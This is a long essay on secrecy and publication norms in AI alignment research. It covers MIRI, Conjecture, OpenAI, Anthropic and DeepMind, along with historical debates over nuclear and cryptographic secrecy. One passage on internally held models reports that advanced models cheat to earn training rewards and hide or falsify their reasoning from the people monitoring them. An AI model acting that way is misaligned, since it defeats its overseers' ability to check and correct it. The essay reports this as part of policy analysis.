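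In *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* (2023), Thane Ruthenis proposed a rule for individuals handling exfohazards, Yudkowsky's word for information that harms society when it spreads. Under this rule, if Alice tells Carol about an idea that Alice considers dangerous, Carol should keep it to herself even if she considers it harmless, unless she also learned it some way other than being told by alignment researchers. Alice can then speak openly to Carol without first persuading her of the danger.

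One reader took the proposal to mean that Carol must also stay silent if Bob, who has nothing to do with the research, thinks it dangerous. Any sufficiently worried person could then veto discussion of anything. Ruthenis answered that only the judgement of the person who passed on the idea was meant to count. The reader accepted this and restated the rule to say that Carol must not repeat an idea before a certain date if she would not have learned it before then except from someone who thought it dangerous.

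The clarification deals with Bob, but it still gives Alice a veto over everyone she confides in. Carol also has to guess when she would have found the idea herself. If she was already working on something similar, the conversation may have restricted her own research, so she could reasonably prefer not to hear such ideas. Conjecture's access lists at least recorded who had agreed to what.

### What Conjecture published and withheld

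By November 2022, Conjecture had published a good deal for a company of its age. Its eight-month retrospective covered a paper on how to break neural networks into understandable parts, a widely read post that treated language models as simulators, and several essays on why alignment is hard. Conjecture judged that most of its efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment. It thought it had lost months polishing its work, partly to impress funders and partly to avoid embarrassment, and it did not blame secrecy for the lack of progress. It promised to publish faster, including work that was imperfect or "even stupid".

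Conjecture took nearly the opposite view to Soares, who thought outsiders gain little from half-formed ideas. It had found in conversations with other researchers that the field had a lot of knowledge in short, unpublished experiments, and it wanted outside criticism. It exempted infohazards from its promise to share such work and defended its infohazard policy, which it said bound all employees. But it did not report how many projects were secret, how often the outside reviewers had refused a release, or what staff thought of the rules. As far as Conjecture knew, one other organisation had privately adopted a similar policy.

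In February 2023 Conjecture applied the policy to its new main research agenda. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) introduced the agenda, which aimed at AI systems whose limits people could predict, as a step towards full alignment. Conjecture reviewed the post under the policy before publishing it and thanked its external reviewers, so the outside check operated at least once. It described the goal but withheld the technical details, arguing that most other developers were racing to build the most powerful and general systems they could. Conjecture had originally justified secrecy on the ground that alignment research might turn up capabilities insights, but it was now withholding the technical substance of its main alignment proposal, much as MIRI had done.

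Conjecture later put a shorter version of the policy on its website, still dated July 2022. It keeps the same levels and procedures but drops the promise of better guidelines without providing any. The original post named Yudkowsky, Christiano, Hubinger and the researcher John Wentworth as people Conjecture was considering as outside reviewers. The shorter version still refers, in a passage on leaks, to a list of "Trusted Sources" earlier in the document, but it names nobody, so a reader could not tell whose approval a release required.

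Leahy announced in March 2026 that Conjecture was closing, and he was leaving to become US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI. Conjecture's published rules do not cover what happens to secret projects if the company closes.

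## Why frontier labs keep research confidential

Frontier labs sell the systems that their research improves, so they would keep many results private even if none were dangerous. By contrast, MIRI had nothing to sell, and Conjecture wrote its rules to cover danger rather than trade secrets. Frontier labs also cite danger, and when one doesn't publish a paper, outsiders usually can't tell whether the deciding reason was commercial or safety-related.

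### Competition, theft and danger

Labs give three reasons for confidentiality: competition, theft, and the harm others might do with the research. The competitive reason comes from the cost of training. In a post about its dispute with Elon Musk, OpenAI (2024) said its founders realised in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise. A company that must earn or borrow that much does not want rivals to copy its methods for free.

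The main theft risk is to a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Anthropic's framework for complying with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, covers the protection of weights. Security concerns can also limit what labs publish in research papers, since a detailed description of a lab's computing systems may help an intruder.

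Disclosure can cause harm through misuse or acceleration. Misuse means using a model or a finding for a bad purpose, such as writing fraudulent emails. Acceleration means speeding up other developers' work, and it was the main fear at MIRI and Conjecture. A lab can limit misuse by restricting access to the model while publishing the training method, but to limit acceleration it has to keep the method confidential.

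A lab that finds a way to train the same model with half the computing power has several reasons to keep the method secret. Secrecy preserves its cost advantage, denies the method to any government that has stolen an older model and wants to improve it, and avoids speeding up other developers. The lab can truthfully cite any of these reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether competition alone decided the matter. The reasons are easier to tell apart for other kinds of information.

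| What the lab keeps private | Competition | Theft | Misuse or acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method of a model on sale | Rivals have to work it out themselves | Little effect, unless the method reveals the lab's security | Slows other developers, but does little to stop customers misusing the model |
| Weights | Rivals and customers have to pay for access | Protects what a thief most wants | Users can't strip out the safeguards |
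| A way round the model's safeguards | Avoids embarrassment | Little effect | Attackers can't copy it while the lab looks for a fix |
| An unflattering test result | Protects sales | Little effect | Little effect, unless the result describes an attack |

Unflattering test results reveal the most about motive, because a lab that withholds one can seldom point to a danger.

### From the OpenAI charter to GPT-4

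OpenAI expected to become less open before it had anything to sell. In January 2016, weeks after the organisation's launch, co-founder Ilya Sutskever emailed Elon Musk and others about an article warning that someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware could use open-sourced work to build an unsafe AI. Sutskever concluded that it would make sense to share less as they got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup". Sutskever added that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes" (UPI, 2024), so OpenAI's early openness also helped it compete.

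In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it was publishing most of its AI research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future. It also expected those concerns to make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important. The charter did not mention commercial rivalry as a reason to publish less. It described competition as a danger, and OpenAI promised that if any careful, well-intentioned project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it.

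The first test came in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that OpenAI would release a technical paper and a much smaller model, but withhold the full model, the data and the training code. OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. The announcement quoted the passage on publishing from OpenAI's charter and described the decision as an experiment that OpenAI was not sure was right. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that few would do so at first and that the field would use the time to discuss what to publish.

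OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's 2019 report on the process, explains that the gaps gave people time to study the risks and benefits of each size before the next came out. In August, OpenAI wrote that misuse of that month's version, or a finding by a research partner, could still change its plans for the full model.

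When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported a survey by partners at Cornell University in which people gave the model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next smaller version. Partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

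This result may mean that withholding the model prevented misuse, or that GPT-2 was never very useful to criminals. The delay also didn't fully control access, since two researchers from Brown University released their own version of the full-size model in August. Leahy, then a student in Munich, had also tried to reproduce it but decided not to release the result. OpenAI later described the misuse it had seen with GPT-3, its next model. It had paid particular attention to political influence campaigns, but other attempts at misuse were more common than it had expected, including spam for dubious medical products. OpenAI had listed spam among its fears in 2019, so it had predicted some of the kinds of misuse but was worse at predicting which would matter.

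Critics objected to the way OpenAI had presented the danger. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued on its website that it was risky to hint at dangers without backing them up. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Clark, who had welcomed MIRI's policy as a source of data, defended OpenAI's in similar terms. He thought the field would one day need precedents for handling high-stakes research and would have to create them.

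In March 2023, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-4 without disclosing how it had trained the model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no details of the model's size, hardware, computing power, data or training method, and explains the omission in a single sentence citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications".

The report did contain one technical result with some bearing on safety. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, from much smaller models. It fitted the curve

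$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

where $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the computing power used in training, and $c$ is a floor that more computing power can't remove. The small models had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and the prediction was accurate. OpenAI argued that knowing a model's abilities before training helps people make decisions about safety. But it plotted computing power as a fraction of GPT-4's own and did not give the fitted values of $a$, $b$ and $c$. Readers could see that the method worked without learning how much computing power GPT-4 had needed. OpenAI also included a long account of the model's risks, and planned to show further details to outsiders who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against scientific openness.

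Keeping a training method secret makes the model harder to copy, which helps against both competition and acceleration, but it does not stop a customer from misusing the finished model. Sutskever, by then chief scientist, told Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe'*, that the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment". He said safety would become an important reason later, when models were capable enough to do serious harm.

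That secrecy also affected alignment work. When Kahn asked how OpenAI had made GPT-4 less likely to invent facts, Sutskever answered, "We just teach it not to hallucinate." Ryan Lowe, who co-led the alignment team, gave more detail. He said OpenAI had spent about six months making the model safer and easier to use, partly by training it on people's ratings of its answers, and had drawn on feedback from ChatGPT users. Because a more truthful model is also a better product, OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep the details of this work secret.

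### What the labs publish now

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement and later co-founded Anthropic. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into three kinds. Capabilities work makes models better at any sort of task, and Anthropic generally does not publish it, to avoid speeding up progress. "Alignment capabilities" work develops ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science" tests whether those methods succeed and studies what happens inside the models.

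These categories don't settle what Anthropic publishes, because a better way of training a model to be helpful may be worth a lot of money, and a discovery about a network's inner workings may suggest a better design. Chris Olah, another co-founder, explained in 2023 that Anthropic regards no area of research as automatically safe to publish. It weighs each release's expected benefit to safety against the risk of acceleration, and has a formal infohazard review for hard cases. Olah declined to detail what Anthropic considers safe, because he thought that would be irresponsible. Outsiders therefore know which factors reviewers weigh but not how they tend to decide, much as readers of Conjecture's policy knew its procedure but not its criteria. Some observers have suggested another obstacle to publication, that few people at Anthropic have both the knowledge and the time to review a paper that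 is probably harmless.

Some safety publications do not depend on a researcher winning that argument. The 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages severe risks, requires two kinds of public document. Risk Reports describe what the models can do, how they might cause harm and what Anthropic has done about it. Frontier Safety Roadmaps set goals for safety work. Anthropic grades itself against these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, argues step by step that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely. It also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. The company's *Frontier Red Team* regularly publishes evidence on what models can do in areas such as cybersecurity.

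Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules for what look like more plainly commercial reasons. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the *Financial Times* interviewed seven current and former DeepMind scientists and reported in April 2025 that the company was vetting papers more strictly. Extracts in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describe a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and state that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine DeepMind now releasing the work on the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most large language models use.

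A six-month embargo suits a company that wants a head start, but it protects much less well against misuse, since a dangerous technique is usually still dangerous six months later. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the scientists also described DeepMind holding back work that showed Google's models performing poorly. It is hard to see a safety reason for that.

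DeepMind kept publishing alignment research. The same week as the newspaper's report, DeepMind's safety researchers released a 145-page paper on their approach to making AGI safe. The company also publishes safety reports on its models, though not always promptly. Sixty British lawmakers accused it in August 2025 of breaking its commitments by releasing its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

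OpenAI's public rules deal more with releasing models than with publishing research. OpenAI (2025) explained in an update on its voluntary commitments that its Safety Advisory Group assesses risks and advises the company's leaders, and that a board committee can delay a major release. According to its account in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying a model whose dangerous capabilities reach the "High" threshold, and before further developing one whose capabilities reach "Critical". It usually publishes a system card with a major model, describing the risks it tested for and what it did about them.

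OpenAI also reviews papers internally. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who worked on the GPT-2 release and helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication rules, left in October 2024. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry, but wrote that for him they had become too much. In 2026 OpenAI issued new principles, the first rewrite since the charter. ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* quotes a passage in which OpenAI imagines having to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", and interprets it to mean that OpenAI may restrict access to its models. Like the thresholds, such a restriction would apply to models and would not determine what researchers may publish.

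### What staff may say

The confidentiality agreements that lab staff sign cover only the company's private information. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even criticism based on public facts.

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused risked losing company equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign and expected to lose his. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never taken back such equity and that the provision should not have existed. OpenAI dropped the clause and released former employees from it, except where the promise was mutual. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that it had put similar clauses in some severance agreements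 and said it was removing them.

These clauses damaged the alignment record because outsiders who can't read a lab's research rely more on what former researchers think of it. Before May 2024, a former OpenAI employee who didn't criticize the company may have been content or may have signed a non-disparagement clause.

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI risks. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It protects employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, and it requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal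 channel. OpenAI supports SB 53 and related measures in New York and Illinois, and cites whistleblower protections as one of their main features.

The California law protects employees who tell the state's attorney general that a model is dangerous, but it does not entitle them to publish the research behind the warning.

### Models held for internal use

By November 2026 the labs' secrecy extended to their most capable systems. Mills's sources said that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The sources said that labs train models by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error process that rewards them for passing tests, and that more capable models are better at earning the rewards by cheating. They also said that researchers had relied on reading the models' step-by-step reasoning, but the most advanced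 models sometimes hid it or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and whether to train new ones at all. Some feared that executives would put profit before safety. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility began in training, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

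Six days later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It also delayed its next frontier model by six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

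A company can benefit from a model that it doesn't release. Some people envision labs keeping their best models and selling products based on them to businesses and scientists. Rivals would then have little chance to study the models, and the labs could use them to speed up their own research. However, a lab that doesn't sell access to its best model gives up a lot of revenue, so the employees who favour internal use are probably not thinking mainly of profit.

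Labs can still report on models they don't release, and Anthropic's August risk report has a section on how it covers them. If the strongest systems hide their reasoning, alignment researchers elsewhere need to know how often and under what conditions.

### Safety as a reason and as a label

In one respect, the labs have a better argument for secrecy than MIRI had. MIRI was protecting theory that might be useful years later, whereas a frontier lab's training methods already work on the most capable systems, and a competent rival could use them at once. The charter's plan to publish safety research and withhold capabilities research also looks sensible, because it lets alignment researchers elsewhere build on the safety work without giving careless developers the capabilities work.

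Anthropic believes that many serious safety problems may appear only in models near human level, and that some safety methods can't be tested on small models. A lab that studies these problems has to stay near the frontier, which is expensive. On this view, commercial secrets help pay for alignment research that the whole field can read. The argument holds only if the lab shares that research, and if its presence at the frontier doesn't speed up the AI race more than its secrecy slows it.

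The main objection is that a company can describe a commercial decision as a safety measure and outsiders can't check. According to Fortune (2024), Brundage wrote when he left OpenAI that AI companies' interests diverge from society's, and that companies cut corners partly because their safety is hard to verify. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, similarly complains that under its current rules Anthropic promises to make a good argument that its models are safe but decides for itself what counts as a good argument.

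A dispute in mid-2026 shows how easily the two motives mix. Anthropic had planned to limit how much its new model, Claude Fable 5, would help users develop competing AI models, without telling them. After researchers protested, Anthropic agreed to make the limits visible, as WIRED reported in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. The limits, which Anthropic called "safeguards", might have slowed a dangerous race and would certainly have hindered its competitors. While they were hidden, a researcher who got poor help from the model might also have blamed her own idea.

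A lab can have commercial reasons for confidentiality and still be sincere about the safety reason. Ilya Sutskever argued for less openness years before OpenAI had a product. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude by the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, probably at considerable commercial cost. Such a decision is better evidence of a safety motive than one that also makes money.

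Another way to tell the motives apart is to look at how a lab shares its defences against misuse. A lab may reasonably decline to publish how it stops people from extracting instructions for a weapon, since attackers could study the defence and find a way round it. But it could still share the method privately with other labs. This would make their models safer, and the lab would give up little except a competitive advantage. If it also refuses to share privately, competition becomes the more likely explanation.

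## The case for publishing by default

MIRI listed the loss of outside criticism as one of several drawbacks of secrecy. Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College who had chaired a large research laboratory, considered it the main one. His essay *The Weapon of Openness* (1989) was about American military technology late in the Cold War. The title comes from the physicist Niels Bohr's remark that secrecy is the best weapon of a dictatorship and openness the best weapon of a democracy. Rivals can also use what an open country publishes, but Kantrowitz argued that the open country gains more than they do in a long peacetime competition.

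He warned readers that researchers, himself included, start out biased towards openness because academic science rewards people for publishing. But he thought people inside secret programmes had their own bias, since access to deeper secrets gives them status and power.

### Errors that powerful people cherish

Kantrowitz adopted the philosopher Karl Popper's view that science advances by trial and the elimination of error, and he thought secrecy interfered with both. Really new ideas rarely get a hearing inside a hierarchy, so an inventor usually has to find supporters outside it first, which is much harder when the project is secret.

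He called an error "ordinary" if people can correct it without embarrassing anyone powerful, and "cherished" if powerful people have staked their prestige, money or political standing on it. In open science, critics attack cherished errors in journals and at meetings. In a secret project, the dispute becomes political and the more powerful side wins, although everyone still uses technical language. Suppose a design choice determines whether money goes to Ohio or Texas. The project's leaders need allies in both states, and admitting a weakness in the design could cost them part of their budget.

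Kantrowitz thought this mattered most for ambitious projects. A team making a small improvement can plan nearly everything, but a team attempting a big advance will make mistakes it can't foresee. MIRI was attempting a very big advance. Colleagues can check a proof in private, but whether the theorem is relevant to real AI systems is a matter of judgement. At a small institute, the senior people making that judgement may also have chosen the research programme.

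Kantrowitz accepted that secrecy can work for a while. At the start of the Second World War, the United States created new scientific organisations, and he thought their recruits would not have tolerated anyone using secrecy to get ahead or to hurt a rival agency. Over time, he argued, people see colleagues abuse secrecy and get away with it, and they start to do the same. To illustrate the temptations, he cited a 1982 order in which President Reagan forbade officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or embarrassment. If Kantrowitz was right, a closed group's early enthusiasm, like that of MIRI's researchers after their first closed retreats, is poor evidence of how well secrecy will work for it ten years later.

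He gave little evidence for any of this. He observed that technology had developed fastest in the most open societies, but those societies differed from others in many ways besides openness. *Balancing National Security Concerns with Scientific Openness*, an American Physical Society article, credits American success in defence research partly to open criticism of failures. But the openness it praises includes welcoming immigrants into classified work, which a secret organisation can do without publishing anything.

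Many private companies develop products in secret without obviously decaying, which is awkward for Kantrowitz's argument. Competition may explain this, since a company that hides its mistakes from itself will lose customers to one that doesn't. Company secrets also tend to be shorter-lived, and customers find many of the remaining errors once a product is on sale. A nonprofit doing closed theoretical research isn't corrected by competition or by customers.

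### Gregory Lewis's reply

Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher, replied to a sympathetic review of Kantrowitz's essay. His main objection was that nobody can work out the right amount of secrecy by listing considerations for and against it. He compared the problem to psychiatric detention. Most people value personal freedom and can easily imagine how locking someone up for his own good could go terribly wrong. But a hospital can't work out from this whether it detains too many patients, or whether to detain a particular one.

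Lewis agreed that secret organisations, other things being equal, reason less well and are more prone to corruption, but he doubted that they keep getting worse. If they do, the harm from secrecy eventually outweighs the benefits, and an organisation should give secrecy up or never adopt it. If the harm stays roughly constant, an organisation can reasonably accept it for as long as the benefits are larger. Lewis pointed to the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, to the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and to defence contractors. All had done secret technical work for decades, and he saw no sign that they were dramatically worse in the 1980s than in the 1950s. He admitted that larger budgets could have masked a decline, but thought that people who believed in the decline had to demonstrate it.

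He also thought it would be surprising if so many organisations with adversaries were all wrong to choose secrecy. Kantrowitz's point about status weakens this argument, because the people who choose secrecy often benefit from it personally.

Another reader suggested that secrecy might improve decisions because people wouldn't have to justify them. Someone hiring for a visible post may choose a Harvard graduate over a more promising but unusual candidate, because that choice will be easier to defend if it goes badly. The argument resembles Soares's claim that MIRI's researchers thought better without an imagined audience. But not having to justify decisions also protects people with bad judgement.

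### Codebreakers and nuclear physicists

Kantrowitz and Lewis both used the NSA as evidence. Its former director, Admiral Bobby Inman, had objected to open academic research on cryptography. The NSA feared that such research would show other countries that their own codes were insecure, and might produce codes the NSA couldn't break. Kantrowitz inferred that the agency expected a handful of mathematicians to find things that other governments' best secret programmes would miss, and he asked whether the NSA might be missing things too.

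The inference is weaker than it looks, since the NSA may have worried because it already knew what the mathematicians would find. That would mean its own secret work had gone well. The agency's fear of unbreakable codes is better evidence for Kantrowitz's view, because it implies that open researchers could get ahead of the agency.

Lewis cited differential cryptanalysis, which attacks a cipher by studying how changes to the input affect the output. He thought the NSA had probably discovered it years before it appeared in the open literature. Others in the discussion objected that IBM had developed the method and given it to the agency. If so, secrecy preserved the lead, but the NSA's closed research didn't create it. One participant estimated the agency's general lead over public cryptography at about 30 years, while another thought the examples implied five at most.

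The nuclear case is better documented. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart, describes how the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried to stop colleagues from publishing evidence that uranium could sustain a chain reaction. In March 1939, Szilard and his friends proposed that physicists send their papers to journals to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. Meanwhile, the physicists would share manuscripts with cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark.

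Leading British physicists supported the plan, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused. The team thought a bomb was many years away and doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement. It also feared losing credit for its discoveries and, as a result, losing funding to develop nuclear power. In April it published an estimate that each splitting uranium nucleus released three or four neutrons, enough to make a chain reaction look realistic. Scientists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, which began official research.

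Szilard had more success in 1940. Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite might work in a reactor. Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish the figure. German physicists later measured a much higher absorption and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thought publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

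Later work makes this less likely. In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) recalculated the wartime measurements, translated the German reports, and found that the German graphite really was unsuitable. Its impurities were equivalent to 6.6 parts per million of boron, a strong neutron absorber, compared with 1.4 in the best American graphite. The German army knew about the boron by February 1942 but considered purer carbon practically impossible to make, and steelmakers needed the country's scarce coke. The Americans had found an exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. If Park and colleagues are right, Fermi's figure would have encouraged the Germans to look for purer graphite, but they would still have lacked the material to make it.

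Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, to withhold a paper on how a reactor could produce the element later named plutonium, which could fuel a bomb. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), American scientists had the idea in May 1940, German scientists in July, and British scientists early the next year. The Soviet Union learned of it only in 1943, through spies. Secrecy therefore gained at most about two months against Germany and nearly three years against the Soviet Union.

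Publishing a result didn't guarantee that rivals would use it. In 1940, American physicists published their discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium, in a leading journal. Ord found that Soviet scientists overlooked the paper for three years. But they noticed that prominent physicists had stopped publishing, and concluded that the United States must be working on a bomb.

MIRI had looked into this precedent before it closed its own research. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises a study by Katja Grace, who concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may not have mattered much because the project was far behind for unrelated reasons. Her conclusion does not support Lewis's stronger suggestion that the physicists' discretion credibly gave the Americans a decisive lead.

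### Telling the right people

Lewis proposed that researchers disclose information in whatever way gives good actors the greatest advantage over bad ones. Often that means publishing, which is the best choice if nobody is likely to misuse the information, if those who would misuse it are unable to or already have it, or if there is no narrower way to reach the people who need it. Otherwise researchers should try to tell the good actors first. Szilard's plan to circulate manuscripts among friendly laboratories was an early version of this. Lewis thought the habits of security services were generally closer to the right balance than those of academics. He gave the cautionary example of al-Qaeda, which began exploring biological weapons after learning that the United States was worried about them.

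His rule gives no fixed default. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe later modelled when publication in AI safety helps protection more than misuse, but people in the field disagree about who the good actors are. Selective disclosure also gives up some of what Kantrowitz valued. Trusted colleagues can correct ordinary errors, but they may share the group's cherished ones, and the young outsider who would challenge those is unlikely to be given access.

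### Openness about safety and about capabilities

Kantrowitz and Lewis discussed secrecy in general. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom asked what AI developers should be open about, and gave different answers for different kinds of information.

He judged openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided that it doesn't reveal too much else. Part of his reason was that people deceive themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its capabilities. A team that overestimates what its system can do will soon see it fail, but may get no warning if it overestimates the system's safety. Outside criticism will therefore probably improve safety work more than capabilities work. Outsiders may also be more willing to work on safety, which benefits everyone, than on making someone else's product more powerful.

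Bostrom noted that this last argument might reverse for a group that is exceptionally altruistic and concerned with safety, because openness could bring in less conscientious people. He added that most groups will probably think they are exceptional, whether or not they are. MIRI and Conjecture could both have claimed this exception, but neither was in a good position to judge whether it applied.

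Bostrom was more worried about publishing algorithms and source code. If every developer has the same methods, the leader has only a small lead. Suppose the leader needs six months to make a finished system controllable, or the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. A developer far ahead can accept the delay or the slower system, but one in a close race may lose its lead to someone less careful. Bostrom considered this a greater danger than faster AI progress overall, and he expected a little more openness to have only a modest effect on the pace of progress.

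Bostrom used "openness about capabilities" to mean telling outsiders what systems can do and what their developers expect next, without necessarily explaining how the systems work. He thought governments and the public could prepare better if they knew what was coming, but rivals who learned how close the race was might take more risks. MIRI's mathematics doesn't fit neatly into any of Bostrom's categories. MIRI intended it as safety research, but Soares feared it would turn out to be capabilities research too, and Bostrom's endorsement excluded that kind of spillover.

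### Building up a young field

Alignment was a small field in 2018, and secrecy harms a small field more because there are fewer other places to learn what a group withholds. Bostrom observed that researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, and that this motive is probably strongest among the most capable young researchers, who have the most to gain from showing their ability. A closed group asks them to give up that chance. Szilard saw the same problem in his own campaign and suggested paying young physicists extra if they held back their work. Gregory Breit, who organised the American censorship of fission papers in 1940, expected to publish them eventually with their original dates. An alignment group could copy both ideas, but neither helps a student learning the subject now. Larks, who reviewed the field for donors, worried that secrecy would leave it impoverished.

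Published work also lets people combine ideas. Bostrom illustrated this with a model that he called too simple to be realistic. Suppose a solution needs $k$ key ideas, and one researcher has probability $p$ of finding any given idea in the time available. Working alone, that researcher finds them all with probability $p^k$. If $n$ researchers share everything, their chance is

$$\left(1-(1-p)^n\right)^k$$

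If solving a problem requires three key ideas and a researcher has a 10% chance of finding each, a researcher working alone has a 0.1% chance of solving it. The chance that at least one of ten researchers solves it is about 1% if they work separately and about 28% if they share what they find. Bostrom used this model to explain why large groups would have an advantage if AI development were closed, but the same arithmetic applies to alignment.

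In the model, a single group might still choose secrecy because it can read what everyone else publishes. It keeps much of the benefit of sharing, while the others lose access to its ideas.

Finally, publishing failures can help other researchers avoid repeating them. Bostrom expected openness to reduce duplicated work in general, and Conjecture found that alignment researchers had learned a lot from short experiments that nobody had written up. But researchers in open fields often don't publish failures either. A rule that permits publication won't change this unless somebody spends the time to describe what went wrong.

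### Where defenders of openness accept secrecy

None of these writers wanted to publish everything. Kantrowitz accepted secrecy in wartime and thought it perfectly justified for the positions of submarines. He also applied his distinction to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned defence against nuclear missiles, which an attacker could try to defeat with decoys that looked like warheads. Kantrowitz wanted the government to keep its decoy designs secret but fund separate, unclassified research on telling decoys from warheads, so that the public could judge whether the defence would work.

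Bostrom thought releasing the code for autonomous weapons was undesirable. He also considered a policy of publishing AI research in the early years and closing it later, when a small lead might matter. He acknowledged that a group can go from closed to open more easily than from open to closed, which is a reason to start closed. Leahy gave the same reason.

The disagreement with MIRI and Conjecture is therefore about what to do when nobody knows whether a result is dangerous.

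| Result | Publishing by default | MIRI's 2018 rule | Conjecture's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific technique with a clear danger | Withhold | Withhold | Secret |
| A theory that might help capabilities in ten years | Publish, unless someone can explain the danger | Withhold, unless someone makes a case for release | Secret at first |
| A safety result with no apparent link to capabilities | Publish | Withhold, unless someone makes a case for release | Can be public from the start |

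Soares and Bostrom disagree most about theoretical work that might help capabilities in ten years. Soares's case for caution was strongest if AGI was distant. Bostrom thought that if advanced AI was distant, most of what researchers published now would have spread widely by the final stage of AI development anyway, so publishing it would do little harm. For MIRI's mathematics, the choice between these views depends largely on how long others would have taken to find the same results.

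## What was kept out of print

Nobody outside MIRI, Conjecture or the frontier labs can list everything these organisations withheld. Outsiders rely on passing remarks, announcements without details, and a few later releases. In the table below, an item is "known to exist" if someone in a position to know has mentioned it without explaining it, "described in outline" if its makers have published the aims but not the substance, and "only inferred" if people's remarks suggest it but nobody has confirmed a particular example.

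| Withheld item | Grade | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|
| Something MIRI decided not to publish in 2010 | Known to exist | Nothing about its content |
| MIRI's solution to the tiling agents problem (2018) | Known to exist | One sentence and a footnote |
| MIRI's research programme begun in 2017 | Described in outline | Aims, tools and a few hints about the mathematics |
| Technical details of Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation | Described in outline | The goal and the reasons for it |
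| Yudkowsky's 2017 requirements for an AGI project | Later released | The lightly edited draft |
| Anthropic's document on Claude's character | Later released | A user's reconstruction, then a revised official version |
| Computing power used to train Claude models | Later released in part | An upper limit for most 2026 models |
| Size and training data of GPT-4 | Known to exist | Nothing in OpenAI's technical report |
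| MIRI ideas that could speed up capabilities | Only inferred | A remark by Soares that he might have some |
| Research that OpenAI staff never started | Only inferred | One former employee's recollection |

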